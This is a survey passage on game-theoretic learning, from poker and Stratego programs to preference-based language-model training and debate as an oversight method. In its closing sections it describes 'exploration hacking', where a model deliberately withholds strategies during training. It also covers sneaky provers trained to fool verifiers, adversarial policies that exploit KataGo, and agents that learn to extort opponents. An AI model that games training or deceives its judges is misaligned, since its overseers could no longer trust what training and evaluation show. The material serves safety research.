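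Sink equilibria give a simpler picture using only pure strategies. An arrow runs from one combination of actions to another if a single player can make that change and gain by it. A sink equilibrium is a set of combinations where following the arrows can lead from any member to any other, but never out of the set. Chicken has two, which are its pure Nash equilibria. Shapley's game has one, the six combinations that fictitious play visits in turn, although the Nash equilibrium gives positive probability to all nine.

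*α-Rank* uses this approach to compare trained agents. It models populations that occasionally switch from one strategy to another and ranks strategies by how much time the populations spend on them. In a coordination game with two pure equilibria, the populations divide their time equally between the two and spend almost none on the mismatched outcomes.

### Whether to replace Nash equilibrium

Milionis and colleagues conclude that Nash equilibrium does not fully describe long-term behaviour. The case for replacing it is strongest when predicting what learning players will do. In games with many players, no uncoupled rule reaches even an approximate Nash equilibrium quickly, whereas simple rules reach coarse correlated equilibria in every finite game.

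Defining a game's solution as the limit set of a learning rule has problems too. The set depends on the rule, so two designers with different rules would assign different solutions to the same game. It can also be too large to be useful. In matching pennies, the replicator dynamic follows closed loops, so every pair of mixed strategies is chain recurrent and the solution excludes nothing, even though the game has only one Nash equilibrium.

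Players may also have a reason to abandon no-regret learning. In Chicken, a driver who always dares teaches a no-swap-regret opponent to swerve, and earns 7 a round instead of 5.25 under the mediator's plan. So the learning rules are not in equilibrium with each other, even though the play they produce is a correlated equilibrium.

The convergence theorems are about learning rules that must work in every game, but a designer usually needs a rule that works only in a particular class of games. In two-player zero-sum games, it hardly matters whether learning reaches a Nash equilibrium or only a coarse correlated equilibrium, because each player's average strategy in a coarse correlated equilibrium is already a Nash equilibrium strategy. Outside that class, using a correlated equilibrium requires a shared signal. A designer who deploys several networks together can provide one by saving all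 the networks at many points in training, then picking one of those points at random and using every network's copy from it, but an agent that plays against strangers has no such signal.

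## How close large game-playing systems come to equilibrium

The hardness results for general games do not apply to two-player zero-sum games. In these games, an equilibrium is easy to compute from a table of payoffs, and it guarantees the player who uses it a minimum expected payoff against any opponent. Poker and Stratego are too large for this method, because a strategy has to cover every "information state" (everything a player might know when it is time to act), and no computer could write out the payoffs of all such strategies. Designers therefore rely on self-play, which tends to cycle through strategies without settling on one. Counterfactual regret minimization, populations of best replies and regularized self-play all prevent this cycling, in different ways.

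### Counterfactual regret minimization

Zinkevich and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) in 2007. It runs a separate no-regret algorithm, usually regret matching, at every information state.

Kuhn poker, which uses only a jack, a queen and a king, shows how this works. Each player pays one coin and receives one card. Suppose that player 1 bets another coin and player 2 holds the queen. Calling wins 2 coins if player 1 has the jack and loses 2 if player 1 has the king, while folding loses 1 coin either way. CFR weights each case by the probability that the deal and player 1's choices lead to it. Each of the two deals has probability 1/6. If player 1 bets half the time with either card, both cases have weight 1/12, so

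- calling is worth 2/12 − 2/12 = 0
- folding is worth −1/12 − 1/12 = −1/6

If player 2 has been calling half the time, its current play is worth −1/12. Its regret for not calling more often rises by 1/12, so regret matching moves it towards calling. Bluffing with the jack now loses money, so player 1 stops. Once player 1 bets only with the king, player 2 does better to fold, and bluffing becomes profitable again. In every equilibrium, player 1 bets with the jack a third as often as with the king, which makes calling and folding equally good for player 2.

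The players' current strategies can keep cycling around an equilibrium while their average strategies approach it. A player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at its information states, so keeping each of these low keeps the total low. In any two-player zero-sum game, if both players have low regret, their average strategies form an approximate equilibrium.

According to Li and Huang, CFR solved two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes, and the strongest poker programs use it. They add that storing the average requires a second copy of the strategy, which takes a lot of memory in a large game. Neural networks add another problem, because a program that learns from sampled games must correct for how likely it was to sample each one. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that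 these corrections make the feedback very noisy in long games.

*Student of Games* (2021) combined CFR with a neural network and search. In Leduc poker, which has six cards, the program's exploitability fell with more training and with more search before each move.

### Populations of best replies

Another approach keeps a payoff table of every strategy it has found, as Oliehoek and colleagues did with GANs. In each round, the double oracle method (2003) computes the table's exact equilibrium, then adds a best reply against each player's equilibrium mix to the table. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO, 2017) use reinforcement learning to find the best replies.

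In rock-paper-scissors with double stakes for scissors, suppose the table starts with only rock. The best reply is paper, and once paper is added, the equilibrium of the table is to always play paper. The best reply to that is scissors. With all three in the table, the equilibrium is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors, and no reply gains anything against it. Simple self-play would have gone from scissors back to rock, but the table keeps every earlier strategy, so each new mix has to hold up against all of them.

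In a game with finitely many pure strategies, the method must eventually run out of new best replies, but it may not improve steadily until then. In this example, the amount an opponent could win per round rose from 1 to 2 before it fell to zero. Rudolph and colleagues point out that each round of the method requires solving a reinforcement learning problem, and that the number of rounds can be large.

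### A pull towards a reference policy

Regularised self-play changes the game instead of averaging the strategies. It charges each player for moving away from a reference policy ρ, often uniformly random play. Sokota and colleagues' magnetic mirror descent, from 2023, chooses the next policy π to maximise

E[q(a)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ)

Here q(a) is the value of action a against the opponent's current policy, πₜ is the player's current policy, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The number α sets how strongly the policy is pulled towards ρ, and η sets the step size.

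With two actions, the solution is simple in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If ρ is a fair coin, then

new log-odds = (old log-odds + η × advantage) / (1 + αη)

The advantage is how much more the first action earns than the second. Without the pull, α is zero and this is the multiplicative weights rule. In matching pennies, suppose that Even shows heads 60 per cent of the time, Odd 50 per cent, and η is 0.1. The distance is measured in log-odds from the equilibrium:

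| | Even's log-odds | Odd's log-odds | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.405 | 0 | 0.405 |
| After, with α = 0 | 0.405 | −0.040 | 0.407 |
| After, with α = 0.1 | 0.401 | −0.040 | 0.403 |

The payoffs still turn the players around the equilibrium, but the division by 1 + αη pulls both of them in. Near the equilibrium, each step multiplies the squared distance by

(1 + η²) / (1 + αη)²

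With pull strength α = 0.1 and step size η = 0.1, a small starting distance shrinks to about 0.7 per cent of its original size after 1,000 steps, but with α = 0.01 and the same η, the players spiral outwards. For small α, they converge only if η is below about 2α, so a weaker pull requires smaller steps.

The price is that the players converge to the equilibrium of the changed game. Matching pennies hides this, because a fair coin happens to be its equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors with double stakes, uniform play is not the equilibrium, and the pull shifts the result:

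| Pull α | Rock, paper, scissors (%) | Best reply wins per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.7, 30.6, 26.7 | 0.228 |
| 0.1 | 41.3, 38.6, 20.1 | 0.017 |
| 0.01 | 40.1, 39.9, 20.0 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 40, 40, 20 | 0 |

With n actions and a uniform reference, the best reply can never win more than α ln n against such a strategy.

A designer can remove the bias by shrinking α, along with η, during training. Perolat and colleagues developed regularised Nash dynamics, which instead moves the reference. Once the policy settles, it becomes the new reference and training starts again. In the example with α = 0.1, a second round lowers the best reply's winnings from 0.017 to about 0.004. If the reference stops changing, the policy matches it and the pull is zero, so the policy is an equilibrium of the original game.

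### Stratego

Stratego has been the main test of regularised self-play. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag, learning what an opposing piece is only when it fights. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. The search methods that succeeded in poker need more computation as the number of hidden possibilities grows. DeepMind (2022) gave the game's length as another reason that poker methods do not transfer, since a win often takes hundreds of moves.

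DeepMind's program DeepNash used regularised Nash dynamics with a neural network and no search. *Stratego Master* reports that DeepNash won 97.1 per cent of 800 games against the strongest Stratego programs on the Gravon website and 84 per cent of its games against the site's expert players. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind AI Topples Experts at Complex Game Stratego*, it played 50 ranked matches and placed third among all Gravon players since 2002, behind the best humans.

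Sokota and colleagues then built Ataraxos, which uses magnetic mirror descent. The reference policy for moves picks a movable piece at random, then one of that piece's legal moves at random. Training begins with a strong pull toward this policy and large updates, and reduces both over time. The program stayed underdeveloped when the designers weakened the pull too slowly, and when they weakened it too quickly, it improved fast at first but lost its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

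During a match, Ataraxos also uses search to choose its moves. A separate network, trained on self-play games, predicts the identities of the hidden pieces. The program samples complete boards from these predictions, plays out the candidate moves on them and averages the results. It then makes one more regularised update to its policy, for the current decision only, and draws its move from the updated policy. In the match described below, it used 1,000 playouts of 40 moves each and took about 1.3 seconds per move.

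Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks. Ataraxos won 15, lost one and drew four. The designers told Niemeijer that the program would not adapt, and paid $100 for each win and $50 for each draw on top of a $1,000 fee, so the champion had time and a reason to look for weaknesses. Two evenly matched players would produce a result this one-sided less than once in 3,000 series if the games were independent, but these games were not, because Niemeijer changed tactics between them. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

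The Stratego system cost a few thousand dollars to train. It used 163 million self-play games, about 1/30 as many as DeepNash, at about 1/500 of DeepNash's computing cost. Zewe (2026) reports in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* that the work appeared in *Nature* on 30 September 2026.

The match is strong evidence that Ataraxos plays better than people do, but much weaker evidence about its exploitability, which depends on how it does against the best possible opponent. Only one person, Niemeijer, searched for a best reply, and only over 20 games.

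### Exact exploitability

Rudolph and colleagues measured exploitability exactly, which requires smaller games. They wrote code that calculates best replies in under two minutes on ordinary hardware for five games with 6 million to 27 million information states. One is a version of Liar's Dice, and the others are versions of tic-tac-toe and 3 × 3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. All five are far larger than Leduc poker, the usual benchmark.

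They compared seven learning methods:

- NFSP, a neural version of fictitious play
- PSRO
- ESCHER, a neural version of CFR
- regularised Nash dynamics
- magnetic mirror descent
- PPO and PPG, two general-purpose methods from single-agent reinforcement learning

PPO and PPG reward randomness and limit how far the policy moves in one update, so they contain rough equivalents of both penalties in magnetic mirror descent. Researchers had still often dismissed PPO for games with hidden information because they expected self-play to cycle.

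For each method and game, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds each, then ran the best five again with ten new seeds. The total was 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each. PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent reached about the same exploitability, the lowest overall. NFSP and regularised Nash dynamics matched them in a few cases but usually did worse, PSRO succeeded only occasionally in one game, and ESCHER was never competitive. The methods ranked similarly when the trained programs played each other directly.

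This is the best available evidence on the choice of method, because exploitability does not depend on which opponents the experimenters pick. Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge its limits. They tested the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, not the many later variants, and in preliminary runs exploitability was still falling for all the methods after 10 million steps. They also expected the result, and two of them had helped to introduce magnetic mirror descent, although they published the settings and results of every run. The runs used more randomness than is usual in single-agent problems, which may explain why earlier tests of PPO went badly.

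Monitoring exploitability with less computation may help in larger games. In the version of regret matching that Li and Huang analysed, the growth of a number the algorithm already computes closely tracks exploitability. Using this growth for monitoring reduced the number of best-reply calculations by a factor of 126 in Kuhn poker and 64 in Leduc poker.

### Continuous actions

When an action is a location or a division of a budget, a player has infinitely many options, and an equilibrium may spread probability over several separate regions. Simple neural policies often collapse onto one region. *DiffNash* (Wang, Satish and colleagues, 2026) represents each player's mixed strategy with a diffusion model, which can produce actions in widely separated regions. It trains the model with a version of multiplicative weights for continuous actions. In each round, the player samples actions from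 its current model, gives each a weight that grows exponentially with its payoff against the opponent, and retrains the model on the weighted samples.

They tested it on two zero-sum games with three competing methods. In a forest game, guards choose where to patrol and thieves choose where to cut trees. Averaged over six forests, DiffNash's exploitability was 35.6 per cent below that of the strongest competitor. In Colonel Blotto, where players divide a budget among battlefields, the reduction was 24.7 per cent. That average hides a split:

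| Blotto version | DiffNash | DiffFP |
|---|---|---|
| 6 battlefields, symmetric | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 10 battlefields, symmetric | 1.72 | 1.51 |
| 6 battlefields, radial | 0.50 | 1.04 |
| 10 battlefields, radial | 0.53 | 1.45 |

DiffFP also uses diffusion models, but it improves actions by following the slope of the payoff. In the radial version and in the forests, the payoff is flat in many places, so it has no slope to follow there.

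None of these strategies is close to unexploitable. In the hardest forest, the best reply found for a thief earned about 660 against DiffNash's guards, and exploitability was about 620. Both figures are estimates from an evolutionary search for good replies, so the true values could be higher.

### Superhuman programs that lose to weak attackers

KataGo, a Go program, shows that a very strong system can still be highly exploitable. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026), people in the Go world had thought even one win would be a success, because KataGo had dominated professionals at that handicap.

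In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers that won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attackers play Go poorly but win by leading KataGo into positions where it makes serious blunders. In the best-known example, KataGo misjudges whether a ring-shaped group of its own stones is in danger. The attack also beat other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided.

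If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, these attackers gained at least 0.94 per game out of a possible 1, so KataGo was almost as exploitable as a program can be. A likely explanation is that self-play rarely reaches such positions, so the network never learns to judge them. Hidden information can't be the cause, because both players see the whole Go board. Like this attack, Farnia and Ozdaglar's test of GANs freezes one player and trains the other.

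KataGo's developer responded by training the program on positions from the attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports what happened when researchers retrained the attacker against newer versions. "Visits" are the positions KataGo examines before each move:

| KataGo version | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original target | Superhuman settings | Over 97% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
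| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The new attacks still used ring-shaped groups, though the last one needed a larger, oblong ring. The lower win rates suggest that the extra training made attacks harder to find, but the weakness remained even with much more search. In effect, the developer was adding one best reply at a time, as PSRO does, in a game with an enormous number of them.

Ataraxos may also have a flaw that its excellent record against people does not reveal, as KataGo did. Training an attacker against a frozen copy of Ataraxos would be a harder test than any match with a champion.

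### Six-player poker

With more than two players, even a perfect equilibrium strategy can lose. Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus still won at six-player poker using methods designed for two-player games. Six copies of the program played each other using a form of counterfactual regret minimization, which produced a rough strategy for the whole game. With six players, low regret guarantees only that the copies' average joint play is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium. That guarantee doesn't extend to games against five humans, whose play isn't correlated in the same way.

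During play, Pluribus searched a few moves ahead. A search that assumes one fixed way of continuing can choose a predictable move, as in the example where a program always plays rock. Pluribus therefore let each player in the search choose among four continuations: the rough strategy itself, or a version with more folding, more calling or more raising. In 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it won about 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. (A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.)

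Poker's rules forbid players from cooperating, and the professionals did not cooperate against Pluribus. This probably matters, because a player in the three-player majority game loses mainly when the other two act together.

The methods behind Ataraxos also work outside two-player zero-sum games. Sokota and colleagues used them to set new records in two- to five-player Hanabi, a cooperative card game. They also beat the best earlier programs at *dou dizhu*, in which two players team up against a third. As with Pluribus, the evidence consists of results with particular partners or against particular opponents.

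### Opponent shaping

In repeated dilemmas, ordinary learners often settle on an equilibrium that is bad for everyone. Opponent shaping tries to steer them to a better one. The best-known method, LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), appeared in 2017. Player 1 assumes that player 2 is about to take a gradient step, and lowers its own loss as it will be after that step:

L₁(θ₁, θ₂ − η∇₂L₂(θ₁, θ₂))

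Player 1's parameters now appear twice, because they also affect the direction of player 2's step. The rule uses player 2's loss, so it is not uncoupled in Hart and Mas-Colell's sense.

Take the prisoner's dilemma in which a gift costs the giver 1 and brings the other player 3, and repeat it many times. Player 2 gives with probability y in every round. Player 1 gives only after player 2 has given, and then with probability c. Their average payoffs per round are

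- player 1: (3 − c)y
- player 2: (3c − 1)y

An ordinary learner playing as player 1 lowers c, because returning gifts reduces its payoff. Once c falls below ⅓, player 2 loses by giving and gradually stops. If the players start at c = 0.5 and y = 0.2 and take very small steps, all giving ends.

Now suppose player 1 anticipates a step of size 0.1 by player 2. Raising c makes player 2 more generous, and at the same starting point player 1 gains more from this than it loses by raising c, so it raises c. The players eventually settle at c = ⅓ and y = 0.8, where player 1 earns about 2.1 per round and player 2 earns nothing. This point is not an equilibrium either, because player 1 would gain by lowering c if player 2 stopped learning.

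The outcome can be fairer when both players shape each other's learning. In the original LOLA experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of ordinary learners mostly defected, while pairs of LOLA agents usually learned to reciprocate cooperation. This mutual reciprocity is an equilibrium of the repeated game when players are patient enough.

Later methods address LOLA's weaknesses. Stable opponent shaping (Letcher and others, 2018) reduces LOLA's anticipation of the opponent's learning where it would stop the players from settling at a stable critical point of the original game. Model-free opponent shaping (2022) does not need the opponent's loss or its derivatives. It treats the opponent's whole learning process as one long game and uses reinforcement learning to learn how to influence it. Two such agents can learn to cooperate, but against an ordinary learner in the repeated prisoner's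 dilemma, an agent trained this way learned to extort its opponent.

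## Equilibrium as a goal in training language models

Self-play has also spread to language models, where two policies compete to write the answer that people prefer. The usual alternative is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns a score r for each answer from their choices, and training pushes the language model towards high scores. Most reward models follow Bradley and Terry's formula from 1952:

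P(y ≻ y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(y′) − r(y)))

Here P(y ≻ y′) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. A majority prefers whichever answer has the higher score, so no scores can fit a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A group can have such a cycle even if every member is consistent:

| Share of people | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 25% | A, B, C |
| 40% | B, C, A |
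| 35% | C, A, B |

In this group, 60 per cent prefer A to B, 65 per cent prefer B to C, and 75 per cent prefer C to A. If the training data compare each pair equally often, the reward model gives C the highest score, because C wins the most comparisons overall. The reward model predicts that about 52 per cent prefer C to B, when only 35 per cent do. A language model trained only to maximise this score would always answer C, although 65 per cent of the group would prefer a model that always answered B.

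Now let two policies each choose an answer, and let each policy's payoff be the probability that a random person prefers its answer. The payoffs always add up to 1, so the game is zero-sum apart from a constant, and the minimax theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium. Against a policy that gives the three answers with probabilities a, b and c, the margin above one half is

- 0.10b − 0.25c for answering A
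- 0.15c − 0.10a for answering B
- 0.25a − 0.15b for answering C

All three are zero when a = 0.3, b = 0.5 and c = 0.2. In any three-way cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The reward model scores C highest, but C gets the lowest probability here because the vote between A and B is the closest.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, made this equilibrium a training goal. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which receives a prompt and two answers and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first. Write P(π ≻ π′) for the average of this probability when π writes the first answer and π′ the second. The goal is

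π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

The players are interchangeable, so the value of the game is ½, and no rival policy can beat π* more than half the time on average.

A preference model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on. Munos and colleagues therefore charge each player for moving away from a reference policy μ, usually the language model before this stage of training:

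P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ)

This regularised game has exactly one equilibrium for every positive τ. To find it, their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats two steps with step size η:

1. Mix the current policy πₜ with the reference: π̃(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ).
2. Favour the answers that do well against the mixture: πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ π̃(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π̃)).

Magnetic mirror descent has a similar pull towards a reference but compares answers with those of the current policy, not the mixture. For Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues prove that

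KL(π*_τ, πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π*_τ, πₜ) + 2η²

where π*_τ is the equilibrium of the regularised game. With suitably shrinking steps, the divergence after T updates is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), and this applies to the last policy. For τ = 0.1, the bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 updates.

Munos and colleagues tested a neural version of their approach on summarising online posts, with a larger language model, PaLM 2, as the judge. The best version beat an RLHF model 60 per cent of the time and beat the 12 other models in the comparison. An equilibrium policy would do the same, but none of the 13 rivals had been trained to beat this one. A model trained only against the fixed reference policy beat that policy 94 per cent of the time but won 15 per cent of comparisons with the RLHF model. Munos and colleagues say the experiment does not establish that their approach is better than RLHF, because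 the two used different learned models of preference and the settings were not tuned for each method.

### From the average policy to the last one

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed that training needs only one policy. Because the game is symmetric, a no-regret learner can play against itself, and its average policy approaches equilibrium. In practice, the policy produces several attempts, and the reward for each is the share of the others it beats.

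Their guarantee does not cover the last policy. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot chose where to walk, and the preferences formed a cycle, with each direction losing to those just ahead of it. The robot's chosen direction kept rotating, and its positions formed the full circle that the equilibrium requires only when taken together over the whole of training. Swamy and colleagues did not test language models, for which using an average policy would mean storing many copies of a huge network.

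Later methods therefore aim to make the last policy converge. In *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) apply magnetic mirror descent and periodically replace the reference policy with the current one, as in DeepNash's training for Stratego. This removes the bias that a fixed reference causes. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) use extragradient steps in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use optimistic multiplicative weights with no pull towards a reference.

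| Method | Policy covered | Guarantee with exact updates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play (Swamy) | Average | Original game, 1/√T for standard learners |
| Nash-MD | Last | Regularised game, 1/T |
| Magnetic | Last | Original game, in the limit |
| Extragradient | Last | Regularised game, geometric; original game, about 1/T |
| Optimistic weights | Last | Original game, geometric after an initial phase, under a condition |

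These guarantees assume that the probability of every possible response is a separate parameter. This makes the game convex-concave, so the exponential lower bound for min-max problems does not apply. The bound could matter when a network produces the probabilities, and Bernasconi and colleagues list language models among the applications of min-max optimization.

The number of possible responses also matters. The extragradient theorem requires a step size below 1/(2N), where N is the number of responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces and answers of 100 pieces, N is about 10⁴⁷⁰, so the theorem gives no useful rate for a language model. The condition for optimistic weights is that some equilibrium gives every response positive probability. The three-answer example meets this condition, but it would no longer do so if we added a fourth answer that everyone dislikes, and most strings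 of words are such answers.

Exploration is another obstacle, because a policy learns about an answer only by producing it. With a fixed reference, a designer needs a small τ to get close to the original equilibrium. But in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) show that the inefficiency of standard iterative methods can grow exponentially in 1/τ. They propose a method that explores deliberately and avoids this exponential growth.

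### Results on language models

Zhou and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on prompts about safety. A second copy of Gemma, trained on human comparisons, supplied the preferences and also judged the results:

| Method | Best win rate against the reference | Extragradient's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| Extragradient | 77.4% | – |
| Nash-MD | 72.9% | 53–56% |
| Magnetic | 71.9% | 51–53% |

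The comparison did not include a method based on a reward model. Zhou and colleagues see a sign of non-transitive preferences, because the magnetic method beat Nash-MD directly but did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference. This is weak evidence of a cycle, since ranking the magnetic method first, Nash-MD second and the reference last fits all three results.

Wang and colleagues trained a similar Gemma model for three rounds. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers 80 per cent of the time and the starting model's 10 per cent of the time, and rated the rest as ties. Training on the same number of prompts without self-play gave a win rate of only 30 per cent. Keeping the reference fixed also gave worse results. Four rounds of training raised the average score of Meta's Llama-3-8B on a set of general benchmarks only from 33.2 to 34.0.

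The clearest comparison with reward-based training comes from Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, who rebuilt a method called Direct Nash Optimization and tested it on two small models in 2024. They used AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares answers to 805 prompts, with an adjustment for the judge's liking for long answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a standard method that assumes a Bradley-Terry reward without training a separate reward model. These are the adjusted win rates against GPT-4o:

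| Model | Before | DPO | Direct Nash, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | 37.0% | 45.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8% | 7.1% | 18.4% |

The game probably does not explain these gains. The theory behind Direct Nash Optimization concerns the average of all the policies, while the practical version keeps one policy and trains it with the same loss as DPO. The practical version also has a teacher model score each answer from 0 to 6, and such scores cannot represent a cycle of preferences among the answers to a prompt. The two methods also used different data, with DPO learning from a fixed collection of older answers and the Nash method learning from new ones written by the model itself and by GPT-4o. Removing GPT-4o's answers lowered performance by between 6 and 10 points, as did each of two other changes.

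GPT-4o was also the judge, and Tsai and colleagues cite evidence that judges favour models trained on their own data. Each setting had only one training run. Mistral's answers became more than five times as long.

None of these studies measured how exploitable a trained language model was. Chen and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues did measure exploitability in small simulated games, where their methods came close to equilibrium. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the magnetic method and two others failed to converge, possibly because each update received only ten gradient steps. Chen and colleagues lacked the computing resources to repeat their tests on a language model. The overview *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) still describes designing these algorithms as delicate, because the last policy converges only if the updates are careful and conservative.

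### What a mixed policy means for users

Munos and colleagues argue that a mixed policy reflects the diversity of human preferences better than one fixed answer. In their example, three types of people are almost equally common and their preferences form a cycle. A tiny change in the share of each type makes a reward-trained model switch from always giving one answer to always giving another, while the equilibrium mix hardly changes.

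However, the equilibrium protects a policy from rival policies, which is different from serving users well. In the group of three rankings above, the outcomes would be:

| Policy | Users who get their favourite | Users who get their least favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium mix | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Always B | 40% | 35% |
| Always C | 35% | 25% |

The reward model's choice, C, gives slightly more users their favourite than the equilibrium mix does, and gives far fewer their least favourite. A model given each user's group could give everyone their favourite. The mix may also give two users different answers to the same question by chance.

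The equilibrium includes a mix of answers only when preferences form a cycle or are exactly tied. If there are only two answers and 51 per cent of people prefer A to B, the equilibrium without a penalty for departing from a reference model is to always answer A, as it would be when training with a reward model. How strongly people feel also has no effect on the equilibrium, unless it changes how often they choose an answer.

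A more serious objection is that the equilibrium depends on a learned judge, which may be flawed. Tsai and colleagues cite a study in which a program that returned the same specially written text to every prompt won 86.5 per cent of AlpacaEval comparisons after the length adjustment. A policy at the exact equilibrium of a game with such a judge might well produce similar text. Keeping the policy close to a reference policy reduces this risk, so stopping short of the original equilibrium can be an advantage.

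### Debate

Some proposals for supervising language models have safety arguments that rely on equilibrium. The best known is debate, from *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Two copies of a model play a zero-sum game in which they argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge decides which wins. Its designers hope honesty is the best strategy, because a false claim is harder to defend than to refute.

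For example, suppose one debater claims to know the sum of a million numbers. The debater must split the list in half and state the sum of each half. If the claimed total is wrong, at least one half has a wrong sum, and the opponent chooses that half for the next round. After 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge can look it up. With optimal debaters, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. With only one adviser, the same judge can check only problems in NP.

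The theorem assumes that the honest debater can find the mistake. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described "obfuscated arguments", in which neither debater can find it. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is wrong and nobody can tell which, an honest opponent who picks a step at random will usually lose. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a version of debate in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with exponentially more time. But it requires the honest debater to be able to carry out every step of a procedure for reaching the answer.

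*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, changes the opponent's task:

1. The prover divides a claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of them and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues there.

The estimator no longer has to find the mistake, because it can give each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9 per cent chance of being right and still reject a conclusion that needs all of them. A prover who doesn't know which step is wrong cannot show that any one estimate is off. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent, provided that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities do not change the conclusion. The 1,000-step argument is not stable,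 so honest provers would have to find stable arguments even for true claims. The theorem does not show that training will find the winning honest strategy.

Experiments have mostly measured whether debate helps the judge. In the 2018 paper, a weak image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9 per cent when two debaters chose them. Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. Khan and colleagues selected their debaters for persuasiveness instead of training them by self-play. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did train debaters by self-play, and judges became about 4 percentage points more accurate. These gains show that debate can be useful before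 it reaches equilibrium, but they do not show how well the judge would do against a debater trained specifically to deceive.

### Prover-verifier games

In a prover-verifier game, a strong model writes a solution and a weaker one decides whether to accept it. Anil, Zhang and colleagues introduced these games in 2021 and found that the rules determine whether an equilibrium is useful. Suppose the prover wants every claim accepted, the verifier wants to be right, and 60 per cent of claims are true. If the prover always sends a blank page, the verifier does best by accepting everything. This is a Nash equilibrium, although the proofs contain no information. If the verifier commits first to accepting only what it can check, the prover does best by writing checkable proofs. Anil and colleagues analysed simultaneous and sequential versions and identified some that provably have the desired equilibria.

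Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models this way in 2024, using school mathematics problems. A "helpful" prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover earned reward for wrong solutions that fooled it. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People with limited time also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, but they missed more errors in the sneaky prover's solutions. The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained solely for correct answers.

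### From equilibrium to a safety argument

*An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) addresses the gap between equilibrium and training directly. It outlines how a company might argue that an AI system doing research inside the company will not sabotage the work. The argument needs four claims:

- training has made the system good at the debate game
- a system that is good at the game is mostly honest
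- the system does not become much less honest while in use
- the setting can tolerate some errors

The sketch does not assume that training reaches an exact equilibrium. The word "mostly" and the fourth claim allow for some error, so the argument suits work in which no single mistake is disastrous. To support the third claim, the company would keep training the system while it is in use. "Exploration hacking", in which a model deliberately avoids trying certain strategies so that training never rewards them, threatens the first claim. Buhl and colleagues therefore require guarantees about exploration, and list how to obtain them as an open problem.

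KataGo has lost to weak attackers, which shows that a high win rate is not enough to support the first claim. A stronger test would be to freeze the debater and the judge, then train a new opponent to win with false answers, much as Kirchner and colleagues did with their sneaky prover.
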